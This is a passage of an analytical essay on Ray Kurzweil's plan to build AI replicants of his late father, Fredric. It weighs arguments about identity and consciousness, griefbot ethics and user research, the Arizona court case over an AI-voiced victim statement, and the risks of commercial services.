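*Silicon Valley is cheerleading the prospect of human–AI hybrids* (2024), a *Nature* review of Kurzweil's latest book, attributes to him the view that "doing trumps being", so a chatbot that acts exactly like someone is that person. The reviewer strongly disagrees and writes that consciousness is not a computer function.

The objection is right about identity, but it doesn't fit everything Kurzweil has said. In his 2005 and 2012 books, he argues that a perfectly convincing copy would be a different person, and he used the phrase "just a copy" with Levy in the same year as the review. The objection applies better to how he talks about his father, where he often seems to ask only for a sufficiently good imitation.

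Levy asked whether the successors of large language models would be conscious. Kurzweil again called the question philosophical, but said that within a few years these systems would respond just as humans do. Anyone who then denied that they were conscious, he said, would "have to say humans aren't conscious".

We have better reason to think other humans are conscious than to think a replicant would be. Each of us knows from our own case that at least one human is conscious, and other humans have the same kind of brain and came about in the same way. A replicant would share only our behaviour, and engineers would have built it to produce that behaviour. This makes the behaviour weaker evidence of consciousness than it would be in a creature that nobody had trained to imitate people. Kurzweil was more careful in 2005, when he predicted that people would accept machines as conscious but called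 this a political and psychological prediction, not a philosophical argument.

Chalmers offers a philosophical argument that again uses gradual replacement. In it, each artificial neuron does exactly what the old one did, so the patient's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron, or some even smaller part, would have to take the patient from a full inner life to none. If it faded gradually, the patient would at some stage have lost, say, all experience of colour while sincerely insisting that everything looked normal. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that consciousness would remain throughout. He assumes that a computer can reproduce what neurons do, but the *Nature* reviewer suggests this might be false if quantum processes matter in the brain.

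Even if Chalmers is right, his conclusion applies only to machines that reproduce the causal organisation of a brain. A language model that writes like Fredric reproduces some of his brain's output by a very different process. It could be conscious for some other reason, but Chalmers's argument doesn't support that idea. If it were conscious, that would still leave open whose experiences it was having.

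Morgan (2025), in *The Singularity Is a Mirror*, rejects the basic premise of the pattern view. He holds that an immaterial soul and mind animate the brain, and that computers process information without grasping its meaning. People know that eggs break, for example, because they live in a world where this happens. If Morgan is right about the soul, no computer could continue a person's existence, however much its builders knew. But he mostly asserts that there is a soul rather than arguing for it. His egg example gives little support, because current language models answer such questions easily, and the two sides disagree about whether the models understand their answers.

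### A million words

The most serious problem for Fredric's replicant is that many different men could have left the same papers. This problem would remain even if every philosopher accepted the pattern view.

Fredric wrote his doctoral dissertation on Brahms, for example, which makes it less surprising that Fredbot named Brahms as the most interesting composer. But Fredric could have written it whether he loved Brahms all his life or was sick of him by 1950 and never wrote that down. Each unanswered yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible Fredrics, so twenty independent questions leave more than a million. Real questions are not fully independent, since a man who loved Brahms probably liked Schumann too, but a life contains far more than twenty of them.

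Counting bits, the ones and zeros that computers store, gives a rough idea of the gap. If Fredric left a million words, at six characters a word including the space, that is 6 million characters. At eight bits a character, it is about 48 million bits.

In 2005, Kurzweil estimated the capacity of human memory in two ways. First, he assumed that an expert masters about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge in a field, such as the board positions a chess master recognises. If this is 1 percent of what the expert knows, the total is 10 million chunks, or 10 trillion bits at a million bits each. Second, he multiplied an estimated 100 trillion connections in the brain by 10,000 bits each, which gives a billion billion bits.

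| | Bits | Compared with a million words |
|---|---|---|
| A million words | About 50 million | 1 |
| The Chicago father's 17,500 pages, at 300 words a page | About 250 million | 5 times |
| Human memory, counted in chunks | 10 trillion | 200,000 times |
| Human memory, counted in connections | A billion billion | 20 billion times |

The larger estimate may be the one that applies to a replicant. Kurzweil wrote that simulating what each brain region does would be enough to recreate human intelligence in general, but that capturing a particular person's knowledge, skills and personality might require simulating individual neurons and their connections.

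This comparison is crude, and some of what it leaves out favours Kurzweil. Much of what anyone remembers is also known to others. Fredric knew German, English and what a piano sounds like, and a language model can learn most of that from other people. But even if 99.99 percent of the smaller estimate were shared in this way, a billion bits would remain that were unique to Fredric, twenty times as many as in the million words. A replicant could do without many of these, such as where he once left his umbrella. The family also has photographs and musical recordings, which take up far more bits than text.

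Other omissions weaken his case. Software can compress ordinary English to about a quarter of its size without losing a word, so 50 million bits overstates how much information the papers contain. Bits also vary in how much they reveal about a person. One frank letter about his marriage might reveal more about Fredric than a whole ledger. And people don't write down a random sample of what is in their minds. Fredric's papers lean towards choir seating and money, as his son has said, so more pages of the same kind would not fill the gaps evenly.

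Other people's memories would help, but Kurzweil himself points out a limitation. In 2005 he wrote that a bereaved person literally loses part of themselves, because their brain had organised some of its patterns around interacting with the one who died. On this account, Ray's brain holds patterns for dealing with Fredric. They might show how Fredric seemed to his son, but not what Fredric was thinking at the time.

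Kurzweil generally answers worries about missing detail by saying that copying will improve at the same exponential pace as other information technology, but this is a good answer only for someone whose brain still exists.

David Chalmers discusses "reconstructive uploading", in which a superintelligent AI rebuilds a person from records such as writings, DNA, video and other people's testimony. Human minds can't take just any form, so even limited records might rule out many possibilities. Chalmers suggests that an AI might get close to a working equivalent of the original brain, but he has in mind an AI with detailed brain images and extensive video. Kurzweil's father, Fredric, left neither, as far as anyone has reported. An AI working from his papers would more likely produce the most probable version of him given those records, and nobody could tell how far that was from the real Fredric.

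The 2025 book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* criticises the plan on more practical grounds. Besides the problem of reading memories from a living brain, it points out that nobody knows how to turn this material into a chatbot that perfectly simulates conversation with a dead person. Chatbots are now fluent enough that the remaining difficulty is mostly in making the simulation perfect. The chapter also questions how far to trust Kurzweil's forecasts. He correctly predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, but claimed in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024.

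### Resurrection without God

Several critics see the plan as religion in technical language. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn reads it as a form of belief in resurrection. The *Nature* reviewer calls Kurzweil's ideas a "gospel of salvation" and thinks the titles of his books echo Matthew's "The kingdom of heaven has come near". Kurzweil would not entirely reject the comparison. In an exchange with Bill Gates in the 2005 book, he said "we need a new religion", because the old ones had mainly served to make death seem acceptable.

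The plan's resemblance to religion doesn't make it wrong, and the hope of seeing one's father again isn't less reasonable because it is old. But Christians who expect the resurrection of the dead believe in a God who knows each person completely, including everything they never told anyone. Kurzweil's AI would lack that knowledge and would have to work from the boxes of material his father left behind.

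## Ethical objections and what studies of users show

Even if a replicant isn't Fredric, it could still comfort his son, reveal what is in his letters or attribute opinions to him that he never expressed. Kurzweil has said fairly little about whether it would be right to make one. In *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, a review essay on Kurzweil's latest book, Sarosiek (2025) argues that he treats moral problems as faults for engineers to fix. She cites a dialogue in the book in which Cassandra, an invented sceptic, asks Kurzweil who will control the technology and who will have access to it. Sarosiek thinks he answers these as if they were technical questions.

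Sarosiek is mostly worried about links between brains and computers, which governments or companies could use to monitor people's thoughts. She never mentions replicants or Fredbot, but her complaint applies well to replicants, since Kurzweil left most of Fridman's questions about their rights open. Her warning that only a privileged few will benefit applies less well. The Chicago likeness was probably very expensive, but *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025), an ethical analysis of AI versions of the dead, reports that Chinese startups have sold simple talking avatars for 20 yuan, about three dollars.

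### Generative ghosts

*Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) defines a generative ghost as an AI agent that represents a dead person and produces new content in character, such as answers to questions about an election held after the person died. Such an agent might also act on its own, for example by earning money for the heirs. The paper calls Fredbot a griefbot. Fredbot isn't a generative ghost by this definition, because it only returns exact quotations, but the replicants Kurzweil plans would be.

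Morris and Brubaker list seven choices that designers have to make. One is whether the ghost represents a human or an animal, such as a pet. Fredbot and Kurzweil's later plans differ on the other six.

| Design choice | Fredbot | Replicant of Fredric | Replicant of Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | His son and granddaughter | His son | Kurzweil himself |
| When it starts | After his death | After his death | During his lifetime |
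| How it presents itself | As "Fredbot", quoting Fredric | As Fredric | As Kurzweil |
| How many | One | One or more | Possibly several |
| Whether it changes | Only if the family adds papers | It could learn about later events | It could learn about later events |
| Body | None | An avatar or a robot | Undecided |

Morris and Brubaker call a ghost that speaks as the dead person a "reincarnation" and one that speaks about that person a "representation". Pronouns, verb tenses and names all affect which kind the user seems to be talking to. Morris and Brubaker give the name "Fredbot" as an example, presumably because it reminds the family that they are typing to a bot.

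"Generative Ghosts", a paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and Jed Brubaker, describes the benefits and risks of AI versions of dead people, which it calls ghosts. A ghost could congratulate a great-grandchild on getting married, teach a widower to cook a favourite dish or help preserve the memories of Holocaust survivors. It could also harm users' mental health, the reputation of the dead, security and society at large. Morris and Brubaker don't think one design suits everyone, and they suspect that a ghost speaking as Abraham Lincoln would carry less risk than one speaking as the user's late wife.

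### Letters written for other readers

Fredric died decades before anyone could have asked him whether he wanted to become a chatbot. He wrote his love letters and job applications for particular readers, and a love letter also reveals something about its recipient. The dead often have little legal protection. Spitale and Germani point out, for example, that European data protection law doesn't cover their data.

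Spitale and Germani summarise rules that Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska proposed in 2024. Ideally, the person being recreated would give explicit consent while alive. Otherwise, the maker should at least get permission from the next of kin. Fredbot meets the weaker standard, because Fredric's son started the project, but it can't meet the stronger one. The people who will talk to the bot must also agree, since the dead person's consent doesn't protect them. Morris and Brubaker imagine an abusive spouse who willingly designs a ghost to go on abusing the family.

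The best defence of Fredbot is that families have always read dead relatives' letters, and biographers publish them. Far more people can read Fredric's papers in Amy's memoir than can use Fredbot, which is open only to the family. Anyone who accepts the memoir will therefore find it hard to object to the program.

This defence is much weaker for a generative replicant. Spitale and Germani note that someone might be happy for their family to read their diary but not for an AI to write new statements from it. A generative model might also reveal things that the writer deliberately left out. In one of Morris and Brubaker's examples, a "generative ghost" correctly infers from patterns in the data that the dead person was gay, which they had kept secret all their life.

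Permission from relatives doesn't resolve every objection, since they may disagree with each other or with the dead person's friends. The engineer Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident, from text messages he had sent her. She released it to the public, and his friends and family had mixed reactions. Fans in China made an AI avatar of the late singer Qiao Renliang without asking his parents, who were outraged.

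Kurzweil's replicant of himself mostly avoids the problem of consent, because he wants one and can decide what goes into it. But his files may include letters from other people, who haven't agreed to have them used.

### Comfort and dependence

Critics fear that people who can go on talking to a dead husband or mother will take longer to accept the death, or never accept it. Morris and Brubaker draw on the grief researchers Stroebe and Schut, who argue that mourners need time to dwell on their loss and time to build a new life, and should control when they move between the two. An AI ghost that sent notifications would take away some of that control. Users might also neglect living people, or let the ghost make their decisions. If the service closed, users might grieve again over what Morris and Brubaker call a "second death".

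Supporters reply that most mourners keep some bond with the dead anyway. Spitale and Germani cite earlier work that found such bonds in nearly 96 percent of mourners, counting things like dreams and talking at a grave. Kuyda said her bot was about accepting a death, not pretending it hadn't happened. Eight years after his fiancée died, Joshua Barbeau talked to a simulation of her on a website called Project December, and it gave him comfort and a sense of farewell.

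Morris and Brubaker point out that people who talk to the dead, at a grave for example, normally have to imagine the replies, and that nobody knows how an AI ghost that replies would affect grieving. They also warn that most of the concerns in this literature come from Western ideas about grief. In China, rituals for dead ancestors are common, and the Māori see ancestors as guardians who support their descendants.

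Kurzweil's own case should worry the critics less than most. He was in his late sixties when he began Fredbot, and his father had been dead for 46 years, so the program can hardly have interrupted the early stages of mourning. That concern applies much more to people whose partner died last month, and companies will probably want them as customers.

In 2025, Spitale and Germani described empirical research on griefbots as scarce. They cite Lindemann, who argues that developers should have to prove griefbots safe and effective before people use them widely, as with an experimental therapy. Some of the recent research covers only who would be willing to use a griefbot, which gives little evidence of how using one affects grief. Fu and colleagues (2025) studied bereaved relatives of cancer patients and, according to *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026),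 found that older people are more likely to resist on ethical grounds.

### Two ghosts each for 16 people

Manning and colleagues, including Brubaker, let people talk to generative ghosts of their own relatives and friends. They knew of no earlier study that had done this. They don't discuss Kurzweil or Fredbot, but their results are directly relevant to his plan.

Researchers recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50 who had lost someone close and were willing to talk to an AI based on that person. Ten chose a grandparent and three chose a parent or stepparent. The other three chose a brother, a friend and a family friend. Two of the deaths had happened less than a year earlier, and three at least 20 years earlier.

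Each participant first filled in a short survey about the dead person's personality and way of communicating. They then had two typed conversations on Zoom, each about 20 minutes long. The ghost spoke as the dead person in one conversation and about them, rather like a family archivist, in the other. The order varied between participants. A researcher with their camera off passed the messages to GPT-4 through ChatGPT, checked the replies, edited them lightly and pasted them into the chat. Each reply took about 60 to 90 seconds. The participants knew they were talking to a simulation, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

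Participants generally preferred the ghost that spoke as the dead person, though Manning and colleagues don't say how many did. One man said it felt as if he "was actually talking with my grandpa". A woman said she was getting closure she had badly needed. Another woman preferred the ghost that spoke in the third person, because the first-person one was "almost too real". For one participant, the third-person ghost happened to be the better likeness, because her grandmother had always talked at her instead of with her.

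Participants often ignored the difference between the two kinds of ghost. Several called the third-person ghost "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it introduced itself as speaking about their relative. Nobody treated the first-person ghost as just a narrator.

Participants also cared more about tone than facts. One stepfather's ghost got his background right but used a greeting he never would have, and his stepson couldn't get back into the conversation. A woman noticed her grandmother's ghost used the wrong Spanish endearments, but she let it pass. Some participants asked about things they had never known, so they couldn't have known if an answer was invented.

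This is a problem for Kurzweil's view that the people who loved the original should decide whether a replicant works. These ghosts were based only on what the participants had told the researchers, with no letters. If that is enough to make a man feel he is talking to his grandfather, then Kurzweil's feeling that a program resembles his father, Fredric, is weak evidence that it does. It also suggests that Kurzweil could have a satisfying conversation with a replicant built from far less than 50 boxes of papers.

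Most participants talked about the risk of becoming too attached, usually with other people in mind. One feared that her brother would become addicted to asking why the death had happened, because "no answer would ever be enough". Another participant worried about himself, unsure whether he would like the person he would become if he used a ghost for months.

The study can't show whether these fears are justified. No participant talked to the ghosts for more than about 40 minutes in total, and the researchers didn't measure grief before or after. All the participants had volunteered, so people who find the idea repellent were missing. A researcher was also there to stop harmful replies, a safeguard that a commercial service is unlikely to offer. The write-up also has some errors. It describes the woman who spoke of closure as having lost her grandmother in one passage, her mother in another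 and her sister in a third.

The delayed replies and the old model may also have made the ghosts less absorbing. A current model that answered at once in a familiar voice might be more comforting and harder to stop using.

### Christopher Pelkey in court

A generative replicant would attribute new statements to Fredric in almost every reply. Spitale and Germani mention one strict remedy, limiting avatars to words the person recorded. Kurzweil's planned replicants would break this rule, which Fredbot already follows.

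A defender could reply that people often imagine what a dead relative would have said. Writing those words down may seem harmless if the writer knew the person well and takes care, and if everyone knows who wrote them. An Arizona court case tested that idea.

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, who was 37, in a road-rage incident. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video that combined real recordings of her brother with an AI likeness. Wales wrote the likeness's script herself rather than having a language model compose it. According to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025), the family's lawyer was hesitant at first but changed her mind after seeing the video. Wales said the video helped with healing.

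According to News-Press NOW, the likeness told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives". It also said the two men could have been friends in another life. Judge Todd Lang said he loved the AI and felt that it was genuine. He spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas, according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had asked for.

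Wales later said at a Harvard panel in October 2026 that she had deliberately not made the likeness forgive Horcasitas, because she didn't know whether her brother would have (O'Grady, 2026, *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*). Read strictly, the quoted line supports her account, since believing in forgiveness isn't the same as forgiving a particular man. But the judge and several reporters took it as forgiveness.

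She told the panel that she wanted the maximum sentence, and she said in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) that she had meant the video to sway the judge. But she tried to keep her anger out of the script and did not have the likeness ask for a particular sentence. Nobody can say how much difference the video made, because ten other relatives gave statements.

On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. In *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, a lawyer's summary, Brown (2026) explains that the appeal judges accepted the real footage but rejected the artificial part because it presented Wales's imagined statements as coming directly from her brother. The sentencing judge knew the video was artificial, but that did not remove the problem. The appeal judges compared the video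 with photographs, shown to a judge in an earlier case, of a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Gault reported that those photographs came close to being unfair but at least showed something that had happened.

The ruling covers one sentencing hearing and doesn't address what a family may do at home, but the judges made much the same distinction as the one between Fredbot and a generative replicant. Wales told Gault that if the ruling stands, she is prepared to read the same script aloud herself before the same judge, which would make it clear that the words are hers.

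At the Harvard panel, the classicist Kathleen Coleman objected to writing a script for a dead person, even when the writer feels sure of the script. "Nobody is ever completely predictable," she said. Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School said the law offers little consistent guidance on digital resurrection.

A recreation that starts out private may later become public. Spitale and Germani write that the parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, first used an AI version of him to hear his voice again. In 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it publicly as part of the parents' campaign for gun control.

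### Companies that control the dead

Few families could build a replicant without a company's help, and a company could exploit that. Spitale and Germani describe a firm that makes an avatar of someone's late grandfather without asking anyone, then offers it to the family for $9.99 a month. They cite Klugman, who compares this to an amusement park that photographs people on a ride and tries to sell them the picture at the exit. A company could also put advertisements in a griefbot's conversations, and bereaved customers may be unusually easy to persuade.

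The company can also change or withdraw the service. OpenAI temporarily cut off Project December's access to GPT-3 after Barbeau's story became public, because it was concerned about bots imitating real people without their consent. The decision was defensible, but it shows that bereaved users may depend on a company they have no contract with. The Chicago son is in a similar position, since Anthropic controls the model behind his father's likeness.

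The best argument for commercial services is that without them, only the rich and people like Kurzweil, who had a research group at Google, could have replicants. Morris and Brubaker suggest ways to make such services safer. Ghosts might reply only when a living person starts the conversation, and they might limit time for someone who seems to overuse them. Regulators could also decide whether a company that closes must give the family its data and the model. Such a requirement seems especially useful, because a family with its own working copy wouldn't lose the replicant if the company failed.

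### The case against lifelike people

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks nobody should make artificial people who seem real, and he can't think of any legitimate reason to do so. His Nautilus essay *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026) responds to Griffin, a product that supposedly passes a Turing test by video. He expects such products to help fraudsters and to make people distrust everyone they meet online. He quotes the late philosopher Daniel Dennett, who warned in 2023 that "counterfeit people" could destroy democracy by manipulating citizens.

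Seth recalls a company that wanted to preserve the testimony of Holocaust survivors. He approved of its plan to record long interviews and play the most relevant clip when a pupil asked a question, much as Fredbot picks out a passage. But the company also wanted AI to generate answers to questions the survivors had never answered. Seth thinks nobody could know whether those answers were right, and he says it makes no sense to ask, for example, what Henry VIII would have thought of Netflix.

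That goes too far for someone like Fredric, who told his son that he would one day make music with computers. It makes some sense to ask what he would have thought of Ray's synthesizer, and it's a reasonable guess that he would have been pleased. Seth's claim that an avatar of a dead daughter would probably paralyse her parents' grieving is also less certain than he makes it sound. He offers no evidence for it, and Manning and colleagues didn't follow anyone for long enough to find out.

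His main objection does apply to Kurzweil, whose Fredric Kurzweil Turing test aims for a replicant that can't be told apart from a real person. Kurzweil could answer that it would deceive nobody because he knows his father is dead, but other people might not know. Morris and Brubaker describe Super Brain, a Chinese company whose AI replicas of the dead can make video calls. Some customers reportedly use them to avoid telling an elderly relative that someone has died.

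Morris and Brubaker propose a digital watermark that would let people check whether the person an AI represents is alive. This would help prevent fraud if companies used it honestly, but it would do less to limit a replicant's influence on people who already know what it is. Judge Lang, for example, knew that Pelkey was dead and that the video was artificial, but still called it genuine.
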